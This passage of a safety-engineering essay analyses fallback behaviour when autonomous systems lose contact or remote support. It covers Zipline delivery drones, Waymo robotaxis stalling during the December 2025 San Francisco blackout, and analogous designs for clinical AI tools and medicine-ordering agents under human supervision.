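Regulators leave much of the choice of what a drone does when it loses contact to the operator, but they want that choice documented. The FAA's 2024 criteria for a Wing drone require it to carry out a predetermined action automatically when it loses the link, and the flight manual must describe that action. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority asks applicants to specify their lost-link procedures and describe the system for ending a flight. Ghana also requires documented emergency procedures, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Kpodji, 2022), a presentation to an industry workshop.

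The closest public equivalent of Zipline's lost-contact procedure is in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which covers non-commercial US flights with human observers. An aircraft that loses contact must first follow a predetermined route to regain the link. If that doesn't work immediately, it must follow a further procedure described in Zipline's application, which the certificate limits but doesn't spell out. For example, an aircraft returning home may not leave the approved area, and each aircraft needs an independent system for ending the flight. There is no detailed public account of what a Zipline aircraft over Rwanda does after losing contact.

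A drone that loses contact has four basic options: continue, return, hold or come down by parachute. The best one depends on how far it has flown. If it loses contact five minutes into the 45-minute route, it can be home in five minutes, whereas delivering the blood and then flying home would take 85 minutes, all unsupervised. If it loses contact after 40 minutes, returning takes 40 minutes and finishing the round trip takes 50, so turning back saves only ten minutes of unsupervised flight and the patient doesn't get the blood.

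A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it has to hold by circling, which it can do only as long as its battery lasts. Bimpe put battery life at 130 minutes, 30 more than the longest flight, so an aircraft on that route can circle for at most half an hour.

A drone can also use these options in sequence. DroneDJ describes a test in March 2025 in which Zipline's engineers cut power to one motor of a newer model. The aircraft struggled back to its dock but couldn't complete the docking manoeuvre, so it opened its parachute and landed on a protective barrier. The test involved a motor failure rather than a lost link, but it shows why a drone needs a second fallback in case the first fails.

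### Hazards that need someone on the ground

An aircraft without a link can still respond to what it can measure:

| Hazard | What a response needs | With the link down |
|---|---|---|
| A motor or flight computer fails | On-board checks, duplicate parts and a parachute | The aircraft can respond alone |
| The battery runs low | A battery reading and a route home | The aircraft can respond alone |
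| Satellite positioning fails | Another way to navigate | The aircraft can respond alone if its backup is accurate enough |
| A crewed aircraft comes close | A way to detect it and software that steers away | The aircraft can respond alone if all the equipment is on board |
| A storm forms further along the route | A new forecast | The aircraft may find the storm only by reaching it |
| The authority closes some airspace | A message from the authority | The aircraft has no way to know |

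Some controls are hard to place in this table. Kpodji proposed a receiver that would pick up the position signals many crewed aircraft broadcast and connect to the drone's autopilot "through the ground control station". If the signals reach the drone by way of the ground station, this control fails with the link, even though it looks local because no pilot would have to act. It also can't detect a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast. Zipline's *Safety Facts* lists an on-board system for avoiding other aircraft, which doesn't depend on the link.

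Newly closed airspace is harder to handle. Suppose a police helicopter has to land at a road accident below the drone's route. The authority can't redirect the drone, but it can estimate where the drone is and warn the helicopter's pilot, because it approved the route and Bimpe wrote that every flight to a given site takes the same one. If the drone's speed is uncertain by 10%, the estimate is off by about 1.8 km after ten minutes, which is good enough for a warning. If the drone improvised a detour, the warning would be wrong. Approving the drone's behaviour in advance therefore partly replaces the missing feedback, because people on the ground can predict what the drone will do without contact.

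A backup link can be simple because there are few commands to send. Ground Control, which sells satellite connections, describes one that carries messages of a few hundred bytes, enough for an aircraft's position or a command such as "go home" or "terminate flight". Zipline was planning a satellite backup in 2019. A satellite link doesn't depend on the phone masts, so a blackout on the ground is less likely to stop both the main link and the backup.

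### When the fallback does the harm

The fallback is a set of commands, so it needs its own table of unsafe control actions. Here H-1 is that the aircraft endangers people on the ground or in another aircraft, and H-2 is that a patient doesn't get blood in time.

| Command | Does not come | Comes and does harm | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
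| Continue the delivery | The aircraft turns back minutes from a hospital where a patient is bleeding (H-2) | The aircraft enters airspace that closed after it lost contact (H-1) | The package drops while people are standing on the drop site (H-1) | The aircraft flies on until it has too little charge to get back (H-1) |
| Return to base | The aircraft flies on with a fault that is getting worse (H-1) | The aircraft turns into the path of others on the same route (H-1) | The aircraft arrives before staff have cleared the cable (H-1) | The return continues after contact resumes, though the hospital still needs the blood (H-2) |
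| Hold by circling | The aircraft flies into a crowded landing area (H-1) | The aircraft circles where a helicopter is about to land (H-1) | The aircraft starts to circle only after it has entered busy airspace (H-1) | The aircraft circles until its battery is flat (H-1) |
| Open the parachute | A failing aircraft falls at full speed (H-1) | The aircraft comes down on a road or a crowd (H-1) | The parachute opens too low to slow the fall (H-1) | Does not apply |

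Returning is safe for one aircraft but may not be for twenty. If a phone mast fails, every aircraft that relies on it may turn back at once. If twenty aircraft arrive together and the cable needs two minutes for each landing, the last would have to circle for 38 minutes, longer than the half-hour reserve on the longest route. The FAA's certificate requires that one system's failure not interfere with other aircraft, but a failed mast is a common-cause failure. It also overloads the pilot. Zipline (2026) reports US approval for one pilot to supervise 100 aircraft. If each one needed ten seconds of the pilot's attention to return to normal, as under Sierra Leone's rule, the last would wait nearly 17 minutes.

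The best-documented scares involve parachute landings. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026), a trade-press profile, records two in Texas by the newer model. In July an aircraft came down on a residential street about three feet from a parked pickup, and in September one landed in a traffic lane of Highway 6. Nobody was hurt. Zipline hasn't given a cause for either landing, so they may have had nothing to do with the link.

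An aircraft descending at 5 metres a second from 120 metres takes 24 seconds to land, and a wind of 5 metres a second would carry it 120 metres sideways. The safe moment to open the parachute therefore depends on the wind as well as on what is below. A field that is empty on Tuesday may hold a market on Saturday. A map loaded before the flight could include market days, but not events Zipline had not been told about, such as a funeral.

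### Zipline's record

Zipline told a Houston broadcaster in September 2026 that it had made more than 2.5 million deliveries since 2016 without a serious injury. If that is right, the rate of serious injuries is probably below about 1.2 per million deliveries, because a higher rate would very likely have produced at least one. The record is impressive, but it combines several countries and aircraft models, and the figures are the company's own. Zipline's wording also varies between "without a serious injury" and "without injury".

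The record is much weaker evidence about lost links, because Zipline hasn't published how often they happen. If one flight in 1,000 loses its link for longer than the timer allows, 2.5 million deliveries include only about 2,500 such flights. The same reasoning then gives an upper limit of about 1.2 serious injuries per thousand flights that lose their link for that long.

DroneXL sent Zipline 30 questions in September 2026 and judged that Zipline answered five in full and ten in part. The unanswered questions included the number of parachute landings and their rate per 1,000 flights. Zipline only partly answered a question about failures of single components, including the radio link. Better data probably exist in Rwanda, where operators must report accidents and incidents within 24 hours and file quarterly reports, according to the Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Operator Certificate*.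 No totals from these reports seem to be public.

The benefits of drone delivery are better documented. Nisingizwe and colleagues analysed 12,733 blood orders that drones delivered in Rwanda between March 2017 and December 2019. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* gives the study's average delivery time as 49.6 minutes, including preparation, against a median of 120 minutes by road. The study put the saving at 79 minutes using estimated driving times and 98 minutes using Google Maps. Both figures leave out the time to prepare the drone's order, so the real saving may be nearer 70 minutes. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the saving ranged from 3 to 211 minutes between facilities. A patient could die if a drone turns back on its way to a hospital where it saves three hours, but the delay would matter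 little where it saves three minutes, so the rule for turning back could reasonably differ between hospitals.

*Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that the study also found a 67% decrease in blood units that expired before use, which is consistent with the advantage of a shared reserve. According to the ITU article, the hospitals Zipline served wasted no blood in 2018, but the published study is the safer source. The mapping review treats a widely quoted 51% fall in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth as unconfirmed.

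*Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a survey in Ghana in which 66.9% of health staff said Zipline had improved emergency response times. This figure reflects staff opinion rather than measured response times. None of these results separates out flights that lost contact.

### Why advice is harder to approve in advance

Engineers can test all 20 combinations of a drone's four responses and the five stages of a route. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for another company's drone requires such tests, in which the maker has to demonstrate that probable failures don't make the aircraft leave its permitted area or go out of control.

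A consultation has far more combinations. Forty complaints, five age groups, ten existing conditions and two pregnancy statuses give 4,000 kinds of patient, without counting their medicines or what the AI advised before the link failed. A language model can also word its answer in countless ways, so nobody can approve every combination and answer in advance.

A clinical AI tool also has no equivalent of the drone's parachute. Once a drone is on the ground, most of the danger it posed is over. Switching off an AI tool stops its bad advice, but the patient is still ill, and the nurse may have no other help. The drone also measures its own battery and position, whereas the AI tool has only the information the nurse types.

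However, a ministry could approve the tool's behaviour during an outage without approving every answer. If a supervisor has been unreachable for longer than the timer allows, the tool could stop giving open-ended advice and offer only a few responses, such as showing a stored dose table, asking for a repeat measurement, recommending referral or sending the nurse to the paper guidelines. The supervisor would then know roughly what the nurse was seeing, just as an air traffic controller knows the drone's route. A good model might have given better advice than any of these responses, but that loss is probably easier to accept for doses than for a question about a rash.

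Some frontier AI systems are more like delivery drones than doctors because they can act in only a few ways. An agent that orders medicines can write anything in its messages, but it has few ways to affect the stock. If it loses contact with the district pharmacist, it could stop placing orders for a week and then order amounts based on population. Planners can test both responses on last year's data before they let the agent order anything.

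## Robotaxis that waited for remote approval in a blackout

A car, unlike an aircraft, can stop when it can't get remote help, but in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stopping was the problem. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood at dark traffic lights until someone on a remote team confirmed that they could go. A clinic's AI tool can depend on remote approval in much the same way, although the software that drives these cars isn't a general-purpose frontier model, and one remote team may have to serve many clinics.

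### From noon to midnight

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi companies to carry passengers. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

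The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the emergency management, fire and police departments. Reports by the Associated Press (2025), Mission Local (2025) and Mass Transit (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026) fill in some of the times.

| Time | Event | Source |
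|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals | Waymo |
| Shortly after 1 pm | The main outage begins and later grows to 130,000 homes and businesses | Associated Press |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
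| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
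| A little after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |

The cars operated adequately for the first few hours. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first detailed explanation, that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It hasn't explained why requests for remote approval jumped at about 5 p.m. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, which may have made junctions without working lights harder to read, and the blackout had also spread since lunchtime. A one-hour test at 2 p.m. would have suggested that the system could handle a blackout.

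Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car after the rest.

The count is of stops, which averaged about two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook it for a count of cars when it wrote in its summary of a later hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo adds that some of the stops were due to congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary merging rather than dark signals. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a stop that long.

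The 96% figure describes how the stops ended but not how long they lasted, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, which means the cars were stationary for more than 53 hours in total. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

### Delayed crews and a busy hotline

SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Three affected the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move the car themselves to let more crews in. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 pm, the city told driverless-car companies to avoid the area near Grant Avenue. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, trying to get its car moved.

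Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average that day, so dispatchers had little time to spare. Seven of the 42 reports involved blocked public transport, and one vehicle lost 41 minutes.

Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Neither count is complete. The city says its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork, and that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the blackout. Nobody has published evidence that a patient died or got worse because of the 40-minute delay.

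The car at the substation was in the way by 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the five o'clock backlog can't explain that stop, and fixing the backlog wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. Waymo told some cars to park and called others back to the depot in waves, and a returning car may have to cross the same dark junctions. When remote help is short, parking the cars nearby is probably better than recalling them all.

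### A check that worked for one car at a time

In STPA terms, the driving software is a controller that sometimes needs approval from a second controller, the remote assistant. The assistant doesn't steer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the assistant sends a signal about the safest action, and the car then normally drives on. The two relevant hazards are that a car enters a junction when another vehicle is in its path (H-1) and that a car blocks a road somebody else urgently needs (H-2).

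Remote approval guards against H-1, and it makes sense when only one car needs it. A person may understand a police officer's hand signal that the software can't interpret. On an ordinary day the answer comes quickly, so the car blocks the road only briefly. Waymo says it introduced the rule early on as a precaution, and that the rule worked in smaller outages.

The weakness is the assumption that cars need help at different times. Waymo won't disclose how many remote assistants it has for each car, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 40 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 80 a minute. If 40 requests a minute arrive independently, fewer than one in 10,000 will come when every assistant is busy. A manager who looked only at days like that could reasonably conclude the team was twice as big as it needed to be.

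Now suppose a blackout raises the rate to 100 a minute. The backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after eight minutes it stands at 160 and a new request waits two minutes. By then, each car that joins the queue will meet the CPUC's definition of a stoppage event, even though the assistants are working no slower than before and every car is following its rules. The blackout is a common-cause failure because it makes many cars uncertain at once, and their requests delay the help that each of them relies on.

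The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If 800 cars each send one request for every eight minutes they spend driving, they send 100 a minute in total. Once 160 are waiting, the other 640 send only 80 a minute, which the team can just handle. The wait for an answer then settles at about two minutes.

But a confusing junction also takes an assistant longer to assess. If each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the team can answer only 53 a minute. The wait for an answer then settles at about seven minutes, more than triple the wait at 30 seconds, with more than 370 cars standing still.

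Answering requests in a poor order can make the delays even worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Suppose five cars are queuing at a junction and an assistant approves the fifth one first. It can't move, and its approval may be out of date by the time the road ahead is clear. Answering the front car first could free all five. Assistants should also answer a car in front of a fire engine before one at a quiet corner, even if the car at the corner sent its request first.

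### Why stopping was not a safe fallback

Stopping a car at a junction prevents H-1 by creating H-2, though it looks cautious because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. A clinic makes the same mistake when it requires a remote doctor's review before any child gets a dose.

A "minimal risk condition" is the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's main standard, SAE J3016, needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. Under the standard, a level 4 car has to handle its own failures, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3. On that view, the safety of Waymo's cars depends partly on its remote assistants, and their capacity needs as much attention as the brakes.

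The harm a stopped car does depends on where it is and how many others have stopped. A single car is harmless at the kerb, and other drivers can usually get round one in a junction, but three in a junction can close the road. Testing the fallback on a single car would therefore miss most of the danger. Regulators had some warning of this danger, as city officials reported dozens of standstills in the months before the CPUC approved Waymo's driverless service in 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

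A better fallback would begin before the junction. A car likely to need approval could send its request a block early and pull over if no answer came. If it was already at the line, it could wait perhaps 30 seconds, then creep forward when its sensors showed a clear gap, as people do at a four-way stop. Proceeding without approval would add some risk of H-1. Waymo could estimate how much by counting in its records how often assistants told a car to wait when its software would have proceeded. It doesn't seem to have published that number, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the approval was worth the blocked roads.

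The same problem arises without a blackout. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that in November 2026 a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes.

### A busy team or a dead link

In the first days after the blackout, it wasn't clear whether the cars had lost contact with the remote team or the team had too much to do. Axios reported that the outage had knocked out mobile networks, and experts suspected that lost service had cut the cars off. Smith listed this as one of several possibilities. Another was that the remote team answered, but the cars' software rejected every action they proposed.

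Waymo described a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, which suggests overload, because a backlog can form only if requests get through. Some cars may still have had a weak connection or none. There seems to be no public official record of which mobile networks failed that day, where, or for how long. Lost service may therefore have contributed, but the available evidence doesn't support it as the main cause.

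The two problems look alike from the street, but they need different remedies:

| | Lost link | Overloaded team |
|---|---|---|
| What the remote team sees | Cars go silent | Requests pile up |
| What the car can detect | No connection | A good connection but no answer |
| Effect of adding staff | None | Shorter waits |
| Effect of a new instruction to the cars | None, unless it arrives before the link fails | Can cut the number of requests |
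| Effect of a time limit set in the car | Works | Works |

The last row is the most useful for a designer because a car that acts after 30 seconds without an answer doesn't have to detect why the answer is missing. The car has to time the 30 seconds on its own clock, and its next action can't depend on the remote team.

### Two fixes and the path they need

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the supervisors in March that cars at dark lights in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December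 power outage*).

The alert deals with missing feedback. On the day, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the invented example, new requests were waiting two minutes only eight minutes into the surge, so an alert has to go off within a few minutes to be much use, and somebody needs the authority to act on it without a meeting. The alert would also miss a collapse in mobile service, because requests would fall while hundreds of cars stood still. Waymo would need a second alarm for cars that lose contact.

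Marking the region would reduce the requests that cause the queue. If it cut them by two thirds, the 100 a minute in the example would fall to 33 and the backlog would never form. But the instruction has to reach the cars, and phone masts can fail some hours after the grid does, so it would help to send it as soon as the first cluster of signals goes dark. A car could also infer the blackout without a message, since meeting three dark signals in a row is good evidence that a fourth is dark for the same reason.

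This fix also removes a hazard control. In a blackout, cars now cross junctions with fewer human checks just when other drivers are least predictable. The change is probably right, given the problems the checks caused in December, but it depends on the software being good enough without them. Waymo says its cars recognise dark signals confidently in most contexts, but judging what other drivers will do is harder.

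The region's status becomes part of each car's process model, so it can also be wrong. If power returns to one street while the region is still marked as blacked out, a car there has to trust the green light it can see over the message it received an hour ago. An expiry time on the message would limit how long cars rely on an outdated status, provided Waymo can renew the message during a long outage.

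Neither change helps dispatchers who can't get through to Waymo. The company told the supervisors that the surge had also slowed its answers to the hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, admitted that the company "did not perform well" and promised a line that is always open in large-scale events. Such a line needs its own staff, because if the same people also handle the cars' requests, another surge will slow their answers to dispatchers when the city most needs them.

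Waymo doesn't seem to have published a test of these changes under a load like December's. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Crowds probably caused that gridlock, not dark signals, so it is little evidence of whether the blackout fixes work. But a fleet can evidently still get stuck when a single event affects many cars.

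### What regulators did in 2026

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo conceded at a CPUC conference on 9 January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but withheld its figures. Waymo released the totals three weeks later. The CPUC already collects more detailed data on such stops, but Waymo claims the data are confidential, so city planners get no feedback on where the cars stopped or for how long. In February, San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises, and access to these data. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the CPUC needed to address in its rulemaking.

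The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, went further. It had been preparing new rules since before the blackout, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area electronically, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set training standards for remote assistants and let the DMV limit fleet sizes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

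The 30-second rule would have made a large difference to a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes, but it covers calls from first responders. The queue that failed was the one for cars waiting for their own remote team, and the DMV's summary mentions no limit on that wait. The two-minute rule governs when the company sends the instruction, but a car waiting for approval to cross a junction may receive the instruction and still be unable to leave.

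Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* links that term to manual intervention, such as a person driving the car away. If the DMV applies it that way, companies could leave out more than 96% of the stops on 20 December, since those cars eventually resumed driving on their own. A car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and then continues on its own might not be reported.

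The CPUC has moved more slowly. According to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff asked Waymo on 1 May how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and on 14 August they approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. In late October the CPUC was still working on its new rules, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

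After the July gridlock, Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill on how robotaxis should behave around emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Separately, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

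### Clinics that share one specialist team

A remote team of doctors is in a similar position to Waymo's assistants. Suppose four specialists support 60 clinics and spend five minutes on each question, so they can answer 48 an hour. They normally get 20 an hour, but an outbreak, or a software update that makes the AI tool refer more cases for review, could raise this to 80. After two hours, 64 questions would be waiting, and a new one would wait 80 minutes. That is too long for a newborn with suspected sepsis, who should get a first antibiotic within an hour.

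Outages can also cause a surge in questions when the connection returns, which Waymo's case doesn't show. If a region's link goes down for an afternoon, the tablets store their questions and send them all at once when it comes back. Three questions from each clinic make 180, and because new ones keep arriving at 20 an hour, the specialists need more than six hours to catch up. By then, many of the stored questions will be pointless because the nurse has already treated the patient or sent them to hospital. If the tablets first prompted nurses to confirm which questions they still needed answered, and 120 were dropped, the specialists could catch up in a little over two hours.

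The specialists also need to take questions in order of urgency. The tablet can attach a deadline to each question, based on the patient's age and symptoms, so that nobody has to read all 180 to find the one about the newborn. It should also show the nurse the expected wait. A nurse facing an 80-minute wait can then turn to the printed dose table immediately. If the screen shows only "waiting", the nurse may lose half an hour before giving up.

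A clinic's nearest equivalent to stopping the car is referring the patient to the district hospital. This is a sensible fallback for one clinic with one difficult case, but if 60 clinics each refer two extra patients on the same evening, the hospital receives 120 more people, quite possibly during the same blackout. A health ministry should therefore work out what happens when every clinic uses its fallback at once, and agree in advance which patients can safely stay where they are.

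More staff would shorten the queue, but a ministry can't pay for enough specialists to cover its worst day. It can do more by reducing the number of questions they receive, as Waymo did. During a surge, the tool could take routine doses from its stored table and send only the unusual cases to the team, if the ministry has approved this in advance.

An AI agent that orders medicines could overload its supervisors too. It might ask a district pharmacist to approve any order based on a doubtful stock count. That works when a few clinics report late, but if the national database fails for a week, every count becomes doubtful. A pharmacist trying to clear all the requests would soon approve orders without reading them, and the agent would treat each approval as a real check. It would be safer to cap the number of requests and have the agent send clinics whose orders nobody has had time to review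 an amount based on the population they serve.
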